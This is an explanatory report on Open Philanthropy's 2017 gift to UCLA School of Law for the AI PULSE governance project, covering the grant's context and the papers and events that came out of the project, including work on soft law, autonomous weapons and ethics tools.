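# Open Philanthropy's 2017 gift to UCLA School of Law for research on AI governance

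## The gift of May 2017 and Open Philanthropy's early AI governance funding

In May 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, recommended a gift of $1,536,222 to the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for fellowships, research and meetings on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence. AI governance means the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape AI's effects on society. Two UCLA law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, led the work within an existing research programme, the Program on Understanding Law, Science and Evidence (PULSE). Their project, AI PULSE, brought scholars together in 2018 and 2019 and published a series of papers on AI law and policy.

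### The funder and its reasons

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, a month after the UCLA gift. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It "recommended" grants because the money belonged to its donors, mainly Tuna and Moskovitz. Good Ventures therefore has its own public entry for the gift, *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, with the same amount, date and purpose.

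Few philanthropists were funding work on AI risk at the time. Open Philanthropy had begun doing so in 2015, when, according to *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later account by Berger and Oehlsen for the organisation, the field was so young that there were few obvious ways to improve matters. Open Philanthropy funded academic research, new institutions and training. It gave grantees a good deal of freedom and ended up funding researchers who disagreed about what the risks were. The open-ended gift to two UCLA professors fits this approach well.

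Open Philanthropy was concerned with "transformative AI", its term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a far higher bar than most people have in mind when they call a technology transformative, but it does not require human-level or superhuman intelligence. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (December 2020), Luke Muehlhauser gave an unlikely but clear example in which a few narrow systems automate key parts of American and Russian nuclear command and cause an unintended large-scale war. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

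In 2016, a year before the UCLA gift, Open Philanthropy was more confident about funding technical research than policy research. In its case for entering the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the author thought there were already important technical problems to work on, but felt only "preliminarily" that there was also considerable scope for analysing strategy and policy.

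The gift to UCLA was a small part of Open Philanthropy's budget. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the year's recommendations at well over $100 million, so UCLA received at most about 1.5% of the total. Also in May 2017, Open Philanthropy made a grant of $1,337,600 to support the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang (*Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*).

### The people and the terms

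Neither professor had made a career in AI. Parson held a chair in environmental law and co-directed UCLA's Emmett Institute on Climate Change and the Environment. He had degrees in physics and management science and a doctorate in public policy, and had taught for twelve years at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, according to UCLA Law. He had worked or consulted for the White House science office, the US Congress's technology assessment office and the Canadian government. Re, then an assistant professor, worked on constitutional law, the federal courts and criminal procedure, and had clerked for Justice Anthony Kennedy of the US Supreme Court, according to Harvard Law School's *Richard Re, an expert in federal courts, constitutional law and criminal procedure*.

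Re also co-directed PULSE, a programme founded in 2009 that studied how scientific findings enter law and policy. Its subjects included forensic evidence, implicit bias and climate disputes. His fellow co-director, Jennifer Mnookin, had co-founded PULSE and was dean of the law school, so the AI project had the dean's support from the start.

Helen Toner, a senior research analyst who advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy, investigated the grant proposal for Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, Parson and Re planned to employ two fellows over a three-year period, and to produce scholarly research and papers and organise workshops and other meetings. The entry lists the gift under Open Philanthropy's work on risks from advanced AI. It doesn't include a budget, the proposal or reasons for choosing this school, these professors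 or this sum.

Open Philanthropy published much more about its reasoning for a 2016 grant to the economist Robin Hanson. The grant's page, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*, gives the case for the grant, a judgement that Hanson would not do the work without it, the main risk (that the scenario under study might turn out to be foreseeably very unlikely) and questions for later follow-up, including whether the progress so far seemed useful. Outsiders can use those questions to judge the Hanson grant. The only published standard for judging the UCLA gift is the list of planned activities, which a project could complete without having any effect.

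### What UCLA said it would do

UCLA's announcement, on the UCLA Law page *The Science of Solid Policy*, gave more detail. It described a study of "disruptive societal and legal changes" from AI. The fellowships would be full-time academic posts for research and writing on the social, economic and legal implications of AI and machine learning. PULSE would also organise workshops, exercises and publications on AI safety and its legal and policy dimensions. The examples, ordinary for 2017, were face and voice recognition, automated translation and automated medical diagnosis.

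Parson's statement was closer to the funder's concerns. He said the gift would support an inquiry into the effects of "so-called transformative AI", and that technology would bring broad changes which nobody had yet fully imagined. Re wanted to engage students and scholars in unexamined questions about law and new technologies. These aims are compatible, but they could lead a small project toward different research. A legal scholar could study facial recognition for three years and meet most of the aims in the announcement while contributing little to what Open Philanthropy cared about.

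In its advertisement for the fellowship, *UCLA PULSE Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Policy 2018-2020* (2018), UCLA Law asked for "careful, critical advance thinking about large-scale potential impacts" rather than "colorful fictional treatments or relatively immediate consequences". Fellows were to evaluate methods of assessment and prediction, as well as legal, economic, institutional and regulatory ways of preparing for AI and responding to it. They were also to write papers suitable for law journals or other respected outlets. Candidates needed a law degree or another advanced degree. UCLA especially encouraged people with experience in AI or computer science to apply, but did not require such experience.

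The project took this middle course from the beginning. UCLA had opened an earlier round on 4 May 2017, in the month of the award, and UCLA Law's *PULSE Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Policy* (2017) described the work in the same words. Parson and his colleagues later called this focus "mid-range impacts", meaning effects larger than those of today's applications, with AI still mostly under human control.

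Both advertisements offered about $90,000 a year plus benefits. At that salary, two fellows would cost $540,000 over three years, or about 35% of the gift. This rough estimate assumes the advertised salary and planned staffing, but UCLA may have spent quite differently, and each advertised post ran for two years. Even if benefits and other employment costs added 50%, a deliberately generous assumption, the fellows would cost $810,000, leaving more than $700,000 for workshops, travel, publications, faculty time and administration.

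### The climate engineering grant

Open Philanthropy had already recommended $776,095 to UCLA two months earlier for Parson's research on the governance of climate engineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA — Climate Engineering Governance* (2017) describes almost the same plan as the one for AI: hire one or two fellows for three years, do academic research, publish papers, and hold meetings and workshops. UCLA Law's *Fall 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented the two awards together under the heading "Future Law", with a total of $2.3 million.

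The two plans are similar and came close together, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was backing Parson as much as a particular plan for AI, though this is a guess. Climate engineering and advanced AI also pose a similar problem for policy scholars, who have to think about rules for a technology before anyone has used it at the scale that matters.

Unlike the climate page, the AI page does not link to UCLA's proposal. For the climate engineering grant, Open Philanthropy specified meetings "with relevant policymakers" and hoped the grant would positively influence future governance and policy. It expressed no such hope about the AI gift and mentioned no policymakers. This may only be a difference in drafting, but it would be unfair to judge AI PULSE mainly by laws changed or officials persuaded, when its funder had publicly asked only for research, papers and meetings.

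### The largest governance grant before 2019

Muehlhauser, who became Open Philanthropy's programme director for AI governance and policy, listed 37 grants in a footnote to his December 2020 post. The original version of the post, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, groups the grants by the share of each that supported governance work: under 35%, between 35% and 90%, or over 90%. He described the shares as guesses with no official role in budgeting, and chose the cut-offs for convenience.

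Eleven of the 37 grants date from 2015 to 2017, and only four of those are in the top band. These four went to UCLA; to Hanson at George Mason University; to the political scientist Allan Dafoe at Yale; and to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for work by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. The other seven supported governance along with other work at organisations such as OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

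The three smaller grants in the band funded narrower work. Hanson received $277,435, including a top-up of $12,910 in July 2017, to spend three years analysing a future in which AI emerges from the steady accumulation of software and no single actor controls it. He was to hire a research assistant and, ideally, write a book. Dafoe's $299,320 covered two research assistants, travel, conferences and time working in Oxford on the global politics of AI, according to Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* dates the award to July 2017. Danzig's $260,000, which Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security* dates to August 2017, paid for the revision of a manuscript, a workshop and about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Toner investigated that grant too, and Open Philanthropy did give its main reason for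 making it, which was that it broadly shared Danzig's concerns about accidents and emergent risks from new technology.

UCLA received nearly twice as much as the other three together. Its gift remained the largest in the top band through 2018. That year, Dafoe's work, by then at Oxford, received a further gift that Open Philanthropy valued at about $429,770. Danzig's renewal, under Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*, was $400,352. The Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, received $400,000 for a series of AI seminars, according to a copy of the grant entry in Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*.

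| Award | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | George Mason University (Hanson) | $277,435 |
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law (Parson and Re) | $1,536,222 |
| July 2017 | Yale University (Dafoe) | $299,320 |
| August 2017 | CNAS (Danzig) | $260,000 |
| 2018 | University of Oxford (Dafoe) | about $429,770 |
| 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 |
| September 2018 | CNAS (Danzig), renewal | $400,352 |
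| January 2019 | Georgetown University (CSET) | $55,000,000 |

The seven awards before 2019 total about $3.6 million, and UCLA received about 43% of that. The UCLA gift was the largest grant devoted entirely to AI governance for a little over a year and a half, until Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years in January 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. That grant was about 36 times the size of UCLA's.

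The ranking depends on Muehlhauser's bands, which group grants by the share that went to AI governance. A grant to a large organisation could put more money into governance than UCLA ever received and still fall in a lower band, because most of the grant paid for other work. The bands can also overstate a grant's focus on AI governance. Danzig's grant counts as over 90% AI governance, although his manuscript also dealt with biosecurity and cybersecurity.

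### Four purposes, and the problem of sign uncertainty

By 2020 Open Philanthropy had a clearer account of what it wanted from such grants. Muehlhauser named four kinds of work. The first is research into how AI may develop, which capabilities could have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and which intermediate goals would help. The second is research and advocacy for goals the organisation already believes in, such as better ways to gain assurance that advanced systems are safe. The third is field-building, which means finding and supporting capable people and the institutions around them. The fourth is training and advice for governments and companies.

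Muehlhauser did not place the UCLA gift under any of these. On its stated terms, it belongs with the research into developments and goals and with field-building, since it paid for academic papers and fellows who might stay in the field.

Open Philanthropy put so much of its effort into research because it did not know which policies to support. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for this doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, which comes on top of the usual doubt about whether anyone can reach it.

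A footnote to the post works through the cost. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that the chance of the benefit is still 40%, but that the other 60% divides into a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing harm, at a loss of 100 units. The expected value becomes

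(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, yet it is worth half as much. Raise the chance of harm to 40% and it is worth nothing.

Open Philanthropy had raised this worry about its biggest governance grant. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the risk that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might do harm by bringing on premature regulation. Academic research like UCLA's looks safer. If nobody reads a law review article, little is lost except the money spent on it, and a good article may help settle which goals are worth pursuing. Some risk remains because scholars who write about regulating AI also draw attention to the idea.

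Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, in which a few very large successes are supposed to make up for many failures. Muehlhauser's model of a success was a policy research project. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, and in its report Ash Carter and others warned about the Soviet nuclear arsenal as the Soviet Union broke up. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced the law that funded the securing and dismantling of those weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered the case only to prove that governance work can have a very large effect, and it would be unreasonable to hold any single gift to that standard.

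### No renewal by 2020

Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme, also listed examples of work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded it. He named papers on international cooperation, accident risks under competition, testing deep learning systems and semiconductor supply chains, along with newsletters, the Wilson Center seminars and careers advice. The list includes no AI PULSE paper or event, although AI PULSE had published most of its eventual output by then. It does include Danzig's 2018 writing, so another early grantee is represented. The examples were in no particular order, and one entry credits, in general terms, the people who trained and connected newcomers to the field, which could in principle include a fellowship programme.

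The 37 grants also do not include a second one to UCLA. CNAS, the Wilson Center, the Future of Humanity Institute and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours all received renewals, and Open Philanthropy funded Dafoe again after he moved from Yale to Oxford.

The lack of a second UCLA grant on the list does not show how Open Philanthropy judged the first. Hanson's grant has no successor on the list either. CSET had only its first grant when Muehlhauser published in December 2020, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for it the next month, so a grantee with a single entry could still be well regarded. The UCLA money was meant to last three years, and the second advertised fellowship ran into 2020. Muehlhauser also wrote that annual spending varied widely with staff time and the opportunities that arose.

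Toner left Open Philanthropy, studied the Chinese AI field in Beijing and then joined CSET as director of strategy. Re left for the University of Virginia in 2020. In January of that year, UCLA opened an Institute for Technology, Law and Policy to do related work, with Re as one of two co-directors. The institute had a five-year grant of $10.25 million from other donors, according to UCLA Law's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020). It is unclear whether UCLA ever asked Open Philanthropy for more money.

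## The 2018 workshop and the choice to study mid-range impacts

AI PULSE held a workshop called "AI in Strategic Context" in May 2018, a year after the gift. Scholars from law, political science and other fields presented early versions of papers there. The organisers then asked them to write for readers outside their own disciplines, and to speculate a little more than they would among their peers. Seven of the papers and an introduction formed the opening collection of the AI PULSE website, which UCLA Law (2019) announced on 12 March 2019.

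The introduction, *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), explained what the project would study and why. Parson and Re wrote it with two PULSE fellows, Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide.

### Why AI is hard to govern

Parson and his co-authors began with older research on technology, which grew out of disputes in the 1960s and 1970s over energy, weapons, computing and molecular biology. They took two lessons from it. The first is that a technology's effects depend on how people develop and use it, so examining the technology alone is not enough to assess them. The second is that these effects are very hard to predict, even if they look obvious afterwards.

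This leads to a dilemma, which they credited to the scholar David Collingridge. Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course but does not yet know what to guard against. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and users have a stake in the technology and will resist control. Parson had published an article on this dilemma in 2016. He and his colleagues treated it as a real difficulty but not an absolute rule.

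They expected AI to be harder to govern than most technologies, partly because it has no clear definition. It is a loose collection of methods that overlap with other fields, and a legislature that wants to give an agency authority over AI must first define it. Like electricity or the steam engine, AI can also change many other technologies, including the tools of scientific research. Finally, many of the most successful systems are opaque even to experts. In 2017 the machine learning researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared their field to alchemy.

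### The gap between present harms and existential risk

Parson and colleagues sorted most existing work into two clusters. The larger one covered applications already in use or close to it, and familiar legal problems such as liability for self-driving cars, biased algorithms, privacy and unexplained decisions. The other covered existential risk from AI far more capable than people. AI PULSE chose to study the impacts between these two, which had received much less attention. Its leaders wanted questions that suited their training in law and policy, and they wanted to avoid repeating existing work.

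The authors distinguished the middle range from the present by who makes the decisions. The AI products of the time fitted into decisions that someone was already making. Software advised or replaced a doctor, a driver or a stockbroker, or it supported a court or a company. The authors thought this was an accident of what firms could then build and sell. AI enters the middle range when it acts at a scale or scope that no present decision-maker has. It might do a familiar job on such a large scale that the people who now do that job lose their power. It might turn an outcome that nobody now decides, such as the overall result of a market, into a deliberate choice. It might also do things that nobody does today.

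For example, a shop that uses AI to set its own prices is a present-day case. An AI system that set prices across a whole economy would be mid-range, because no single person or organisation sets them all now.

Human control sets the upper limit of the middle range. Within that range, AI is not self-directed, and people still develop and deploy it "to a substantial degree" under their own control. The paper admitted that the extent of control could be ambiguous in practice, but it understated the problem. A government that had handed its economic planning to an AI system might keep the legal right to overrule it but lose the knowledge needed to do so. Researchers on existential risk worry about the same loss of control, so their subject overlaps with the study of mid-range impacts where the stakes are highest.

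The authors gave a wide range of examples. AI might coordinate economic activity on a larger scale than any company does, or take over parts of the work of legislatures, agencies and courts. It might shift power between firms, states and individuals. It might give someone much stronger ways to influence people, for purposes ranging from healthier living to political obedience, and it might undermine the beliefs about human beings that democracies and market economies rest on. The authors expected the first effects to be mainly beneficial, because people would be buying things they wanted. They worried more about uses outside markets and effects on third parties.

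In the abstract of a research paper with the same title, Parson, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) made the stronger claim that these effects "may be of greatest importance". They had in mind both the likelihood and size of the disruption and the chance of influencing it by acting early. They also explained that few people studied mid-range effects because the methods used for present harms and for superintelligence don't work for them. Present harms leave a record that researchers can examine. Writers on superintelligence can stipulate what the technology is like and reason from there, on the assumption that it will overwhelm politics and society anyway.

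AI PULSE chose to study the goals, abilities and knowledge of the people and organisations that make decisions about AI, and how they respond to one another. The introduction covers rich technology firms that can afford speculative research, scarce researchers with their own ambitions, and Chinese companies under varying degrees of state influence. It also mentions a large nonprofit developer whose commitment to social benefit had unclear practical consequences. OpenAI, which fits that description, announced a for-profit arm on 11 March 2019, the day before UCLA announced the website.

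The middle range consists of things that no present actor does, so studying present actors could miss much of it. The best defence of this method is that today's developers and governments choose which systems to build, and those choices narrow what can happen later.

### The fit with Open Philanthropy's aims

Open Philanthropy cared most about preventing catastrophe, yet Parson and his colleagues wrote that they would not focus mainly on "existential endpoints". This looks like a mismatch, and the funder might reasonably have asked why its grantees were leaving research on the worst outcomes to others.

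Their stated reason, that so much excellent work was already under way on both immediate and existential concerns, was also rather weak. Elsewhere in the same introduction, they noted that the existential perspective was less common in scholarly work and that few philanthropists were funding it. A project looking for neglected subjects could just as well have chosen existential risk.

Transformative AI, in Open Philanthropy's sense, could arrive while people remained in charge of it. Muehlhauser's example of an unintended war fits the middle range well, as does "robust totalitarianism", a danger Parson and his colleagues took from another report on AI risk. Workshop author Robert Lempert's *Bezos World or Levelers* (2019) starts from changes in society "at least as large as those of the industrial revolution", which is almost exactly Open Philanthropy's definition.

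The reply seems right about the choice of subject. Law professors were also better placed to study governments and companies than the goals of a hypothetical superintelligence. The middle range would matter less if it were short and AI soon moved beyond human control, but even then the institutions people built during it would affect what came next.

The papers fit less well. Several dealt with problems that would have interested legal scholars and political scientists even if AI never became transformative. Parson and his colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to direct attention "beyond immediate concerns".

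### Regulation, soft law and the lesson of modified crops

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote the paper with the most direct advice for policymakers. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he responded to Elon Musk, who had called for governments to regulate AI as they regulate food, drugs, aircraft and cars. Marchant thought it "safe to say" that governments would not adopt such comprehensive regulation for some time, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and poorly designed response.

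He had several reasons. AI spans industries and the jurisdictions of government agencies. Many worries about it, such as unemployment and biased algorithms, lie outside the health, safety and environmental risks that agencies usually handle. The technology changes faster than regulators can write rules, which he called the pacing problem, and its risks and benefits are uncertain. Governments also fear falling behind foreign competitors.

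Marchant therefore expected "soft law" to fill most of the gap. Soft law means standards, codes and guidelines that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. Organisations can adopt and revise it quickly, try several versions at once and apply it across borders. He called it a second-best solution and acknowledged that only responsible companies comply, that the wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and that a company can use a code to look responsible while changing nothing.

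Much of the paper is about making soft law work better, including ways that others can enforce it indirectly. An insurer can require good risk management before it covers a company, as some did with nanotechnology. A research funder or journal can require compliance with a code, and a business can require its suppliers to be certified. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deceiving customers if it publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it. But the commission can use this power only against companies that have made a promise, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. A court can treat a well-known voluntary standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

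Marchant's other worry was the sheer number of codes. Arizona State researchers later counted 634 AI soft law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from the last three years, according to Tech Monitor. A company could hardly read them all, let alone find the contradictions. With the ethicist Wendell Wallach, Marchant had proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee, which would work like the conductor of an orchestra and would not replace the bodies already writing codes. Its seven jobs would be to

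- collect all significant programmes and proposals in one place;
- look for gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies among them;
- warn of new problems that no programme covers;
- score programmes on their measures and on compliance with their stated goals;
- give interested parties a forum;
- serve as a trusted source for the press and the public;
- bring the relevant parties together to negotiate solutions.

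Marchant left open who would pay for the committee, who would staff it and how it would earn trust. These questions are hard because a committee that scores other organisations' work needs authority or a very good reputation, and this one would begin with neither. An international conference on the idea was being planned when he wrote. In the summer of 2023, the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs and the standards arm of the engineering society IEEE held three workshops to start turning broad soft law functions into specific tasks, according to the Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance*.

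Marchant's forecast about regulation held for a few years and then failed in Europe. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024 without a disaster to prompt it. Carvão and Ancheva, writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, call it the world's first comprehensive law on AI. South Korea has since passed a general AI law. The EU legislated even though most of the obstacles Marchant listed remained in 2024, but he was right that they would cause trouble. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. His forecast has held up better in the United States, where Congress has passed no comparable law.

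Marchant had also acknowledged that soft law can "harden" into regulation as governments learn from it. Europe seems to have followed much the same path. In 2018 the European Commission chose ethics guidelines over new rules, but said it would review the law if necessary.

Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms* (2019) looked for lessons for AI in the earlier fight over regulating genetic modification. Grotto described a technology that, like AI, had American research money behind it, great promise, a long history in science fiction and critics who warned of planet-wide catastrophe. Most scientists and policy elites considered genetically modified products safe, yet the United States and the European Union adopted very different policies. Parson and colleagues identified this difference as the source of Grotto's practical lessons for AI.

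The comparison is useful because Europe and the United States had broadly the same science but ended up with different rules. This suggests that politics and public trust can matter as much as evidence of safety, and that AI developers cannot count on expert reassurance to win acceptance. Two cases can't show which political differences mattered most, since Europe and the United States differ in so many ways.

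AI also differs from modified crops in important ways. *Go Mobilize*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about protests against genetic modification, points out that the crops had little geopolitical importance, whereas people often describe AI as an arms race between the United States and China. European governments could set their crop policy without a treaty, while effective AI rules may eventually need one.

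The EU has again regulated AI more heavily than the United States, as one might have guessed from Grotto's case, but it has been loosening its decades-old precautionary policy on crops. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, reported in June that new EU rules effectively remove the requirements on risk assessment, traceability and monitoring for plants made with newer genomic techniques.

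Osonde Osoba expected regional differences over AI to last. His paper *Technocultural Pluralism* extended Samuel Huntington's argument that cultural friction would drive conflict after the Cold War, according to the abstract on eScholarship (2026), the University of California's open-access repository. Osoba described linked technical and cultural systems, or "technocultures", around AI, and predicted lasting friction between regional regulators. So far, he has been mostly right about the differences. Even South Korea's AI law, which borrows from the EU's, is less prescriptive and does more to promote AI, according to *What makes a good AI law*, a note by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

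### Autonomous weapons and threats of war

Ciara Sterbenz and Robert Trager, political scientists at UCLA, came closest to the project's method of studying actors and their strategic choices. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* (2019) examines how threats between states change when force can be used with little sacrifice.

They used a standard model from game theory. A state makes a threat to get something it wants, and its target has to judge whether the threat is real. The challenger is willing to fight if

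p × v − c > 0,

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what is in dispute and c is the cost of war to it. The target does not know v or c. A challenger that would never fight therefore has a reason to bluff, and the target has a reason to doubt every threat.

Costly signals offer a solution. If making a threat requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would not accept, only states that mean it will make it. A state may make the sacrifice up front, for example by mobilising an army, or make it harder to back down later, as when a leader makes a public vow and would be humiliated by breaking it. Tripwire forces do some of both. These are small units stationed where an enemy would certainly destroy them in a war, so that their deaths would pull their country into the fight.

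Now suppose a strong state acquires autonomous weapons and faces a weak one that cannot do it much harm. The strong state's expected losses from war fall. With invented values of p = 0.9 and v = 100, a war that brings losses of 95 is not worth fighting, because 90 − 95 = −5. If the losses are only 30, the result is +60. The weak state knows that its opponent now has less to lose from war, so it will believe a threat backed by only a modest signal. Sterbenz and Trager thus showed why cheap weapons need not make threats less believable, as some scholars had argued they would.

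They expected other effects to be more dangerous. As cheap weapons replace troops, strong states will find the old costly signals too expensive for the issue at hand. Private diplomacy will not replace those signals, because states make private threats convincing by taking risks, and a very strong state risks little. Strong states will therefore have to rely on their reputation for carrying out threats, which gives them an extra reason to fight when someone defies them. Their targets may also stand firm to protect their own reputations. Strong states may also start to threaten weak ones over minor issues that were not previously worth a war.

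Sterbenz and Trager expected little change in how threats work between states that can badly hurt each other. Sending drones toward a nuclear power does not show that a government is ready to risk nuclear war. As fewer soldiers die in battle, a willingness to risk their lives becomes an even stronger signal. But Sterbenz and Trager worried that fast autonomous systems could encourage first strikes or interact in unforeseen ways, as trading algorithms did in the stock market's 2010 "flash crash."

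The argument is clear, but it depends much more on force being cheap and safe for the state using it than on weapons being autonomous. The paper's main evidence was that no pilot died in 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, but people flew those drones by remote control. The paper left it to later researchers to count whether states with such weapons make more threats over small issues. Ukraine's heavy use of cheap drones against a much larger Russia has also shown that they can help the weaker side. In the paper's terms, this makes the war closer to a symmetric one, but it is also a reason not to assume that only strong states will have these weapons.

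*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* reached specialists in advanced AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Allan Dafoe founded at Oxford, includes the paper in its list of research.

### Bias, politics and two possible futures

The remaining three papers were about the design of algorithms and its effect on people. Natalie Ram's *One Shot Learning In AI Innovation* (2019) was about systems that learn from one example or very few, whereas most machine learning needs large data sets. She argued that growing use of this technique could make AI more biased and harder to understand, and that trade secrecy would play a central part in the harm. Learning from a few examples did become common, but in a different form. Large language models train on enormous amounts of text and can then pick up a task from a handful of examples in a prompt.

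The political theorist Davide Panagia asked in *The Algorithm Dispositif* how an algorithm can be political. He thought that algorithms arrange relations between people and objects, and that critics on the left, who tended to treat algorithms as tools for some people to dominate others, took too narrow a view. The paper is the most abstract of the seven, and it is hard to draw any policy from it.

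The contribution from Lempert, a policy researcher at RAND, best fitted the project's idea of the middle range. He complained that people debating policy mostly extrapolated current trends and asked how to "manage their rough edges". He instead imagined two worlds transformed by AI, one where it restricts people's ability to direct their own lives and one where it strengthens that ability. He drew on historical cases from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and suggested that the goals and structure of the algorithms might push a society toward one world or the other. His argument was openly speculative, as the organisers had asked. He and Parson took up the question again with a group at the 2019 Summer Institute.

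## The 2019 Summer Institute and the last papers

Fourteen months after the workshop, AI PULSE co-sponsored the Summer Institute on AI and Society, which ran from 21 to 24 July 2019 in Edmonton, Canada. Participants spent most of the time on group projects that they chose themselves.

The idea for the institute came during Parson's sabbatical year at the University of Victoria, when he learned that CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, wanted to extend its support for AI from technical questions to social effects and regulation. In an interview published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), *UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute* (2019), he said he then consulted two Canadian colleagues from the technical side of AI, Alona Fyshe of the University of Alberta and Dan Lizotte of the University of Western Ontario. They submitted a proposal,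 CIFAR and AI PULSE jointly funded the institute, and Amii hosted it.

The organisers had different interests. Parson wanted to discuss what AI might do in five, ten or twenty years. Fyshe and Lizotte cared more about ethical guidelines that students and practitioners could use straight away.

Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, report that 80 researchers, professionals and advanced students attended the Summer Institute. Amii had advertised it as training for 30 graduate-level students and early-career researchers. The institute ran alongside a technical summer school on machine learning, and the two groups met for a joint session on the last day.

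### How the institute worked

The organisers thought conversations between disciplines tend to stay shallow unless people have to make something together. But the participants needed some common knowledge first, so the institute opened with a day of short briefings. Each speaker covered what they thought anyone would need to know to join the debate.

The briefings were divided into four sessions. The first covered the technology, and its speakers included Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The second covered current disputes, such as police and military use of AI. In the third, on governance, Marchant spoke about soft law and Brenda Leong about the limits of corporate ethics boards. Lempert and Osoba, who had taken part in the 2018 workshop, spoke in the last session of the day, which covered larger and longer-term questions.

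After that, the organisers gave up most of their control. Any participant, however junior, could post a proposal online and pitch it to the room. The organisers asked for important projects that did not repeat existing work and could make progress in the time available. Projects could take any form, including a research paper, a newspaper article or a work of art. Participants made twelve proposals, then decided which to work on and formed eight groups. The groups worked for about a day and a half and reported to everyone at half-day intervals.

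AI PULSE published the results on 26 September 2019, after a little polishing. The organisers called this approach "explicitly half-baked". They wanted to release the ideas while the event was fresh, and the outputs were too varied for any one journal.

### Two responses to AI ethics principles

The overlapping codes that worried Marchant included many lists of ethical principles for AI. It was hard to say why anyone should adopt one over another, and all were too abstract to guide an engineer's work. Two groups took nearly opposite approaches to this problem, which the organisers had not planned.

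Jordan, Fazelpour and colleagues, in *Creating a Tool to Reproducibly Estimate the Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to turn principles into numbers. Their method takes one principle, such as protecting human rights, and divides it into areas of concern. Each area has questions about practices that an evaluator can observe, and each possible answer has a score. The evaluator then weights the scores and adds them up:

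S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is the score for an answer and each w is its weight. The draft applied this to human rights and bias, and proposed doing the same for principles such as safety and explainability.

The group did not fully settle how to choose the weights. Adding up scores can also hide a weakness, because high scores on other questions make up for it. With three equally weighted questions scored out of ten, a project that scores 6, 6 and 6 gets 18, but so does one that scores 9, 9 and 0, even if the zero means that it has no protection against a serious abuse. Jordan and her colleagues still thought that a rough number was a good way to start a discussion, but they warned that people might read false precision into the scores or use them to end the discussion too early.

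In *From Shortcut to Sleight of Hand*, Geoffrey Rockwell, Emily Black and four others, including the PULSE fellow Elana Zeide, criticised the checklist in the "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI". An expert group appointed by the European Commission had presented the guidelines in April 2019. They call for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. The checklist turns these requirements into yes-or-no questions for developers. Rockwell's group chose it because they expected the guidelines to shape EU regulation and, like the EU's data protection law, to have effects far outside Europe.

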